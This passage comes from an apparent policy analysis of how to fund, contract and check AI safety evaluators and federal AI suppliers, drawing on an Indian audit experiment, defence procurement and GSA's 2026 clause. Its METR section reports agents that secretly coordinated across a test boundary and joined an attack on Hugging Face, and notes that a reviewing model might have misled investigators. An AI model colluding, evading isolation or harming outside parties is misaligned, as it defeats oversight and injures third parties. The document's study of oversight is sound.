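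Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300. The board began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Which change made auditors honest

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new system got all of them. The researchers had only 473 factories, too few to test each change separately. They also expected the changes to work poorly alone. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without auditing any better, and rechecks would be a weak deterrent if factories could still reward leniency with more business.

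The earlier example shows why these changes reinforce each other. The evaluator gains $60,000 by playing down a flaw. If there is a 20% chance that a recheck would expose this, the penalty must be over $300,000 to deter it. If the developer no longer influences who gets the next job, the $60,000 gain disappears, and the penalty only has to deter the evaluator from saving money by doing less work.

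The accuracy bonuses started a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling relative to the old system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, although something else may have changed at the same time.

Higher pay alone probably did little. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the average price under the old system, but the researchers estimated that auditors spent an extra 26,000 rupees travelling to the factories and taking proper measurements. An auditor that cared only about immediate profit would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

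### What differs in AI

A developer can store an AI model and give a second evaluator exactly the same version, which avoids one difficulty of rechecking a factory, whose emissions change from day to day. But disagreements between AI evaluators are harder to interpret. In Gujarat, auditors and recheckers used the same equipment and procedures, whereas two AI evaluators may differ greatly in skill. If the second finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first may have been lenient or just less capable. A bonus for matching the recheck would encourage both honesty and skill, but it would also steer evaluators towards standard tests that another team is likely to repeat.

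Honest reports may also have less effect on developers than on factories. Gujarat's board had legal limits to enforce and could shut a factory down. Most of the dangerous abilities of AI models have no agreed limit, and no law requires outside evaluations of frontier models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A developer could still lose customers, including governments, because of a published report.

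AI evaluators also depend more on the cooperation of the companies they test than auditors in Gujarat did. An auditor could measure a factory's chimney emissions in a one-day visit, but an AI evaluator needs the developer to provide the model early enough and for long enough. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, such work often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Paying SecureBio from a central pool would not have given it more time unless the pool's administrators could set the length of the test as well as the fee.

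### METR's donors and its investigation at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Donors including foundations, individuals and Britain's AISI cover most of its costs, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. But METR uses large amounts of free tokens from developers. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, it acknowledged that the tokens and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

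METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how an evaluator can be independent in one way and dependent in others. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two of METR's employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

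METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of METR's work with OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, but gave it free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. OpenAI also invited the investigators, chose the dates they would cover and supplied the records. It could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR says that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

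METR also says in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions. Still, even an unpaid evaluator that needs access again next year risks losing it by displeasing the developer, just as a paid one risks losing repeat business.

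The investigators used the $400,000 in tokens to read most of the material with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as some of the agents under investigation. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that they couldn't rule out having been misled by the model. METR would have had the same problem if it had bought the tokens with its own money. Using another developer's model would have reduced the risk, but OpenAI would have had to agree to let a rival's system process its confidential records.

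These terms were still better than METR's earlier ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR ran its early pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings, so it asked people not to describe those tests as audits.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a different arrangement: the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. This could solve the problem of evaluators seeing a model only days before its release.

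Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The evaluators have much better access than METR had at OpenAI, but Anthropic chooses and pays them.

Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. A critical evaluation could put that business at risk as well as the evaluation contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the example of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud.

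On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, that the two should have no other significant business with each other, and that payment should not depend on the findings. If Accenture's other work for Anthropic counts as significant, the partnership fails the condition on other business. The letter's conditions allow a developer to choose an evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, so they would allow the conflict in the $500,000 example.

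Other evaluators may provide a check on Accenture. The deal is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to announce more partners. AFP reported that METR was in talks to take part using its own money. If two evaluators with different funding see the same work, each knows that the other may report anything it omits, much as auditors in Gujarat knew that someone might repeat their readings.

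In September, Anthropic said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Employee-like access may help a developer find its own mistakes, but it helps governments and the public only if the evaluators can tell them what they find.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to receive all their reports and make sure the company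 fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, and it does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). A company could therefore choose, pay and dismiss its own auditor and still comply. Factories in Gujarat could do the same under the old system, but a regulator could punish them for what the auditor reported.

The board committee might help by hiring the auditor itself, since managers who want to release a model on time have more reason than directors to prefer a lenient auditor. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late.

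Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who signed the pledge for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". If developers tested one another's models, they would have a commercial reason to find flaws in a rival's product, but they might also go easy on one another to avoid retaliation.

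### Pooled money and neutral assignment

Two proposals would stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. At 2025 levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it. The fund would select and pay evaluators, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

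Even at the low end, five companies would contribute $50 million in total, five times the US testing centre's appropriation for 2026. But a voluntary fund depends on the companies collectively. If one of them supplies a third of the money and threatens to leave after a harsh report, the nonprofit has a reason to avoid assigning harsh evaluators to that company. Compulsory contributions would remove that threat.

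The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an evaluator to each audit. It argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on evaluators that developers select. That argument overlooks the public testing centres in the United States and Britain, although they also depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

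The opt-in fee is the proposal's main weakness, because developers that expect a bad report have the most reason to stay out. Even though audits in Gujarat were compulsory, about 30% of the factories in the study filed no report in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the dirtiest factories were especially likely not to file. A government could discourage developers from staying out by refusing to buy models that have not been through the clearinghouse.

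California is taking a different approach, starting by restricting who may call themselves a verifier. In August 2026, its legislature passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to certify independent organisations to verify AI models by January 1, 2028. Certification can exclude evaluators who are incompetent or have obvious conflicts of interest. But if a developer can choose freely among certified evaluators, they still compete for its business. Gujarat's auditors also held certificates, which the board renewed every two years.

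| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | The developer | The developer |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors, with free computing from the developer | The developer invited METR, which agreed |
| Gujarat's new system | A central pool | The researchers, at random |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse |

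Both proposals come closer to Gujarat's new system than either of the AI arrangements in the table does, but they focus on neutral payment and assignment rather than random rechecks. Without rechecks, evaluators could still profit from superficial work, as under any fixed fee. Repeating one evaluation in five would add about 20% to the cost of testing if each repeat cost as much as the original, and less if the second team checked only part of the work.

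Frequent rotation would also waste more time in AI than it did in Gujarat, because an embedded evaluator may need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex settings like this. A three-year assignment that the developer cannot end would protect the evaluator's independence and give it time to use what it has learned.

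### Scarce experts, secrets and politics

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified evaluators. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and fewer can test for a particular danger such as biological weapons. If only two evaluators qualify, a lottery leaves the developer with little uncertainty about who will test its model. Steady funding from a pool could attract more evaluators, but training them would take time.

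The scarcity of qualified evaluators also makes personal ties to developers hard to avoid. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. A strict ban on such ties could leave a clearinghouse with independent evaluators who know too little. The clearinghouse may do better to exclude people with ties from particular assignments, as Apollo does with people who have financial interests.

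Developers may also object to opening their systems to an evaluator they did not choose, especially one that will test a rival next. Technology can reduce this problem by protecting the developer's secrets during the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Both sides approved the code in advance. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model then went into a secure computing environment, so Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's inner workings. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. But its report to Google was confidential, and neither side published a safety score.

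A serious objection to a federal clearinghouse is that politics could influence its assignments. An official who controlled them could send a favoured developer to a lenient evaluator or leave critical evaluators without work. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials have been suspicious of leading evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

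The Federation of American Scientists wants private evaluators to do the testing, partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also face political pressure, because the government would oversee it directly. A public lottery would prevent officials from choosing who tests which model, but they could still influence the outcome through the accreditation rules.

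Private donations can also create conflicts of interest. Sacks and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor who owns shares in a developer may prefer reassuring results, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may prefer alarming ones. METR has many donors, so it could probably survive losing any one of them, but this protects its independence less if most of them share the same outlook. If a team with different backers rechecked the results, it could reveal bias in either direction.

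## Combining forms of payment and writing the contract

A government can combine several forms of payment in one contract so that each limits the harm another would do alone. For example, Ellis and McGuire's combination of a fixed fee and a price slightly below cost avoids both too little testing and too much. Combining payments also spreads risk. A supplier paid only partly for results still has a reason to try harder, but can survive some bad luck.

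However, each added term costs money to administer. Someone must count the runs if the contract pays per run, and audit the costs if it shares them. In the earlier example, replacing the fixed fee with the mixed payment cut the cost of runs plus expected harm from $122,100 to $55,800, which would justify up to $66,300 in extra administration. But if a missed failure would do only $20,000 of harm instead of $1 million, the right number of runs would be 69. An evaluator on a fixed fee would do none, and the mixed payment would gain the public just $3,100, which could easily be less than the cost of writing and supervising the contract.

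### Letting the supplier choose its contract

A buyer that doesn't know a supplier's costs can't tell which mixture to offer. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole proposed a solution in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In their model, the government can see what the work cost in the end, but not what it had to cost or how hard the supplier tried to save money. It offers a menu of contracts, each with this form:

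payment = a + (1 − b)C

C is the actual cost, b is the supplier's share of it, and a is a fixed sum. Contracts with a larger b also have a larger a. A supplier that expects low costs prefers a large fixed sum, even though it must bear most of the costs, while a supplier that expects high costs prefers to share them.

Suppose half of the possible bidders would spend $450,000 on an evaluation and the other half $500,000, and only the bidders know which group they are in. Any of them could cut its costs by $50,000 with effort that is as burdensome to it as losing $10,000, and by another $50,000 with further effort that is as burdensome as losing $40,000. The government offers either a fixed fee of $430,000 (b = 1) or $235,000 plus half of the bidder's costs (b = ½).

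| | Low-cost evaluator | High-cost evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the fixed fee | $30,000 | −$20,000 |
| Profit from sharing costs | $25,000 | $0 |
| Contract it chooses | Fixed fee | Shared costs |
| What the government pays | $430,000 | $460,000 |

These profits take the evaluator's effort into account. Under the fixed fee, the evaluator makes both savings because it keeps all the money it saves. When it shares costs, it keeps only $25,000 of each saving, so it doesn't make the second one.

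With the menu, the government pays $445,000 on average. If it offered only a fixed fee, it would have to pay $450,000 to be sure that any bidder would accept. If it repaid all costs, nobody would have a reason to save and it would pay $475,000. The menu is the cheapest option in this example, but it saves only about 1% compared with the single fixed fee, and auditing the shared costs could use up that saving.

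Competition can reveal much of the same information, since a low-cost evaluator that fears losing the contract will bid a lower price. Menus are therefore most useful when only one or two suppliers can do the work, as with some tests of biological dangers.

A menu like this also depends on every evaluator doing the same work. An evaluator that plans to run fewer tests expects low costs too, so it will also choose the fixed fee. A government that can't judge thoroughness could therefore give the evaluators that skimp most the strongest incentive to save money.

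### A defence version of the menu

American weapons programmes have the same problem on a much larger scale. *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (Miller and Clift, 2025) reports that Boeing lost $7 billion on a fixed-price contract for the KC-46 tanker aircraft and has said it will no longer bid for fixed-price development work. The paper recommends a cost-plus contract in which the contractor's profit and its share of any savings both depend on the cost it forecasts.

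Under an ordinary incentive contract, a contractor gains by overstating its expected cost. If it keeps 40% of any saving and persuades officials to expect a cost of $500,000 when the true figure is $400,000, it earns an extra $40,000 without saving anything. The government could remove this incentive by offering a profit of $70,000 and a 60% share of any saving or overrun to a contractor that forecasts $400,000, but only $20,000 and a 40% share to one that forecasts $500,000. A contractor that expects to spend $400,000 then earns $70,000 with an honest forecast and $60,000 if it forecasts $500,000. One that expects to spend $500,000 earns $20,000 with an honest forecast and $10,000 if it forecasts $400,000.

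Besser (2025), in *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, also recommends this kind of scheme and wants cost-plus contracts to remain the main form for early development. However, the two studies are not independent, because both are Naval Postgraduate School theses advised by Chong Wang and both build on a 2013 paper that Wang co-wrote.

The evidence consists of theory and simulation. Miller and Clift leave it to later research to test the scheme on a real programme and find out whether contractors would choose as rationally as the theory assumes. They also leave open how to extend it from cost to performance, which is the harder problem in safety evaluation. The programmes they study cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a 1% saving can pay for many accountants, whereas 1% of a £63,000 evaluation contract is £630, which would not pay for one.

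### A tender for safety tests

A tender for testing one model can use a simpler mixture. Take the model with a dangerous failure in 1% of runs, where each run costs $100, a miss does $1 million of harm and the evaluator values a dollar of public benefit at ten cents. The agency could offer:

- a fixed fee of $50,000 for keeping a team ready and writing the report, which cost the evaluator $40,000
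- $90 for each run
- a ceiling of 600 runs
- random rechecks of 5% of the runs, with a penalty of $2,000 for each faked run they find.

The evaluator does 459 runs, the right number, and receives $91,310. It loses $4,590 on the runs but makes $5,410 overall.

An evaluator that invents a result instead of doing the run saves $100. With a 5% chance of a recheck, the penalty for a fake must be at least $100/0.05, or $2,000, to offset that saving. If a recheck detected a fake only half the time, the penalty would have to be at least $4,000. The agency would recheck about 23 runs, for instance by comparing the evaluator's records with the developer's logs of when the model ran and how many tokens it used.

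US courts generally won't enforce a penalty far above the buyer's likely loss. The 459 runs prevent about $990,000 of expected harm, or $2,157 each, so the agency could defend a $2,000 penalty as a reasonable estimate of its loss. It should also hold back the $50,000 fee until the rechecks are complete, because an evaluator that faked every run would owe about $46,000 on average, and a small organisation might be unable to pay that.

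Each part of the contract prevents a different problem:

| Part removed | What the evaluator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Refuses to bid unless the price per run rises to about $167, then does all 600 runs | The agency pays about $100,000, and the last 141 runs cost $14,100 but prevent only $7,500 of harm |
| Price per run | Stops at 230 runs | The chance of a miss rises from 1% to 9.9% |
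| Ceiling | Keeps going if cheaper computing cuts the cost of a run to $85 | 5,000 runs would waste about $376,000 |
| Rechecks | Does 230 real runs and bills for 600 | The agency pays $33,300 for 370 invented runs |

Removing the rechecks does the damage that is hardest to notice. The evaluator can collect $90 for a run whether or not it does the run, so the price no longer encourages real testing, and the evaluator does the same amount of testing as it would for a fixed fee. But it reports 600 runs, so an official who reads the report will think the chance of a miss is about 0.2%, when it is really 9.9%.

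The tender also needs a minimum number of runs, because an evaluator that cares only about profit would otherwise do none. The rechecks catch only invented runs, not clumsy ones. To encourage skill, the agency could add a bonus for finding a flaw that officials have planted, or weight quality heavily when comparing bids, as Britain's AISI did.

### A contract for a model service

An agency might use a model to summarise a million benefit claims a year, at 10 cents' worth of tokens per claim. It could combine that usage price with a spending cap of $10,000 a month, a quality measure and the right to run its own tests.

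For the quality measure, staff might read 400 randomly chosen summaries each quarter and count those without an important error. If the supplier promised 95%, the agency could reduce its payment when the score fell below 93%. A supplier whose true rate was 95% would then have only about a 3% chance of a reduced payment, while one whose true rate was 90% would almost certainly be paid less.

The reduction has to be large enough to outweigh what the supplier would save by switching to a cheaper model. If switching saved 5 cents per claim, the supplier would save $12,500 a quarter on a bill of $25,000. A reduction of 10%, or $2,500, would not stop the supplier from switching, but a reduction of 60%, or $15,000, would. The larger reduction would cost an honest supplier less than $500 a quarter on average.

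Without the usage price, a supplier on a flat fee would gain from discouraging use. Without the cap, an AI agent stuck in a loop could spend a year's budget. Without the quality measure, the supplier could use the cheaper model and still be paid the same. Without the right to test, the agency would depend on the supplier's own scores, perhaps from a different version of the model. Once the agency reaches the cap, new claims must wait or go to staff. A warning at 80% of the cap would give managers time to decide whether to raise it.

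### GSA's clause on testing and model changes

A standard GSA clause now gives agencies a right to test. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and the final text in September, and the clause took effect on October 19. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations and that officials may add it to existing contracts. It covers purchases in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a material feature and handles government data. It probably doesn't cover a contract for safety evaluations, because the agency is buying a report.

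The government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and anything else it chooses, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Agencies can test the system as their own employees use it, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for private buyers. This matters because a supplier could otherwise provide a better version for testing than the one employees use. Agencies that pay by token should settle who pays for the test, though the sum is small. A test of 10,000 questions at 5,000 tokens each would cost $500 at $10 per million tokens.

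The clause also sets deadlines for changes to the model, which Zava and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describe:

| Event | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| It plans to add or replace a model | Give 30 days' written notice |
| It discontinues or replaces a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one |
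| It finds that a change has made the model less accurate or weakened its safeguards | Tell the agency within seven days |
| Another company retires the underlying model | Tell the agency within five business days of hearing, and make best efforts to offer the successor |

The seven-day deadline for reporting a problem starts when the supplier identifies it. In the example above, the model would summarise about 19,000 more claims in that time. A supplier that never looks for such problems has nothing to report, so the deadline gives it a slight reason not to look. Agencies that run their own tests depend less on the supplier's reports.

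FedScoop reports that the government has the right to suspend use of a model at any time. A supplier paid by use loses income from the first day of a suspension, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem, while a supplier that has already received a flat fee for the year may lose nothing until renewal. The clause does not seem to tie payment to test scores, so an agency that wants to pay less for poor answers has to write that into its own order.

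If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order. The supplier must also help the agency export its data in standard formats and must not impose restrictions that make it much harder to move to another service. These terms lower the cost of switching, which lowers the price a supplier can demand at renewal.

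### Objections to the clause

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. According to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, the main complaint was that the draft held companies responsible for things they could not control. Palantir, which builds systems on other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for how someone else's model behaves, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the draft would put duties on publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, even though these publishers may never see government data or deal with the government.

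Economic theory partly supports this complaint. Making a supplier pay for failures encourages care only if care can prevent them. Otherwise, the supplier raises its price to cover the risk or doesn't bid. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. But a platform company chooses which models to offer and can test them before selling them. If nobody bore the cost of a bad model, the company would have less reason to choose carefully.

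GSA met some of these objections in the final text. Subcontractors now have duties under the clause only if they handle government data. PSC (2026), a trade association for contractors, had also asked for a phased start, but the clause took effect three weeks after GSA issued it. The clause still overrides suppliers' own commercial terms (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026).

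Others worry about what the government will test for. The June draft required models to be politically neutral, but the final text calls for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people. A vague standard is also a poor basis for payment, because a supplier that can't tell what will count as a failure may train its model to please whoever is in office. That could make the model's answers less accurate.

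### Performance terms and lock-in

Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets the wider federal policy. It encourages agencies to buy AI by describing the results they want, planning how to check quality and using contract incentives where feasible. It also tells them to guard against vendor lock-in, for example through rights to move their data and clear prices. Legal 500 links the export terms in GSA's clause to this memorandum.

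The memorandum therefore supports contracts like the one for benefit claims, but each agency still has to choose the measure, the standard and the amount of money at stake. Those choices determine whether a supplier gains by doing good work. An agency could follow the advice on incentives but set a 10% reduction that is too small to influence any supplier.

The two aims also support each other, because an agency that can leave easily needs smaller penalties. A supplier that disappoints it risks losing the rest of its business. Suppose the supplier in the example expects to make a $40,000 profit from the agency over the next few years. If switching to the cheaper model adds a 50% chance of losing that profit, the supplier faces an expected loss of $20,000, which is more than the $12,500 it would save in one quarter. A supplier that could cheat for several quarters before the agency noticed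 might still try.

### Which form suits which purchase

No form of payment works well everywhere, and each depends on something the buyer must be able to do.

| Form of payment | Likely effect on quantity | Likely effect on quality | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee for a deliverable | Too little work | Falls where the buyer can't see it | A clear specification, or a supplier that cares about the result |
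| Flat fee for access | Users ask for too much unless the supplier limits them | Supplier gains from cheaper models and shorter answers | Low cost per use, and the ability to switch |
| Per-unit payment above cost | Too many units | Each unit may be careless or unneeded | A reliable count and a ceiling |
| Cost reimbursement | Can grow up to the ceiling | Little reason to skimp, but little reward for skill | Audits and a fee that doesn't rise with costs |
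| Salary | Depends on staff effort and the budget | Good if staff care about the mission | Competitive pay and capable managers |
| Payment for results | More of the measured work, less of the rest | Rises where the buyer measures it | A quick, accurate measure that is hard to game |
| Fixed fee plus a price below cost | Close to the right amount | Better than either part alone, but skill stays hidden | A rough idea of costs, and rechecks |

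The entries combine theory with evidence mostly from medicine and other fields, so they show the likely direction of each effect but not its size.

### Small agencies and shared testing

Many agencies could not run the more complicated contracts in this table. All five agencies whose officials GAO interviewed were short of technical experts, and a small agency may have one contracting officer who buys everything from furniture to software. For such an agency, a complex contract that nobody supervises could be worse than a simple one, because a supplier can exploit an unchecked count or a badly chosen measure.

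But a simple contract can achieve much of the same gain. In the tender above, the agency could keep the rechecks but replace the price per run with a fixed fee for a required number of runs. The cost of runs plus expected harm would be about $79,000 if the agency guessed that 300 runs were enough, and $62,400 if it guessed 600. By comparison, the total is $122,100 under a fixed fee with no required number of runs, and $55,800 at best. An agency that is unsure should therefore guess high, since extra runs cost little compared with a missed failure.

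Agencies can also share the cost of designing a good contract and a set of tests. If the design costs $200,000, no small agency will pay for it alone, but 40 agencies could pay $5,000 each. GSA's clause is one example of sharing, since any agency that buys through GSA gets the right to test without negotiating for it.

The right is of little use without tests to run, but an agreement that GSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, signed in March 2026 could supply some. The agreement supports USAi, GSA's shared platform. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the centre will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real government tasks, and that the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, adds that the centre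 will help develop tools for measuring performance once an agency is using a system. These tools are what a small agency needs most, because a model may change within months of passing its tests.

GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would score models or whether it would publish the results. If agencies can't see the scores, each may have to repeat the same tests. The centre also has a small budget and has lost some of its staff, which limits how much help it can give.

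Developers may also train their models to do well on a benchmark that every agency relies on, so each agency should add a small private test, such as having the model summarize some of the agency's own benefit claims. If a clerk needs five minutes to check a summary, checking 400 takes about 33 hours, which even a small agency can probably spare once a quarter.
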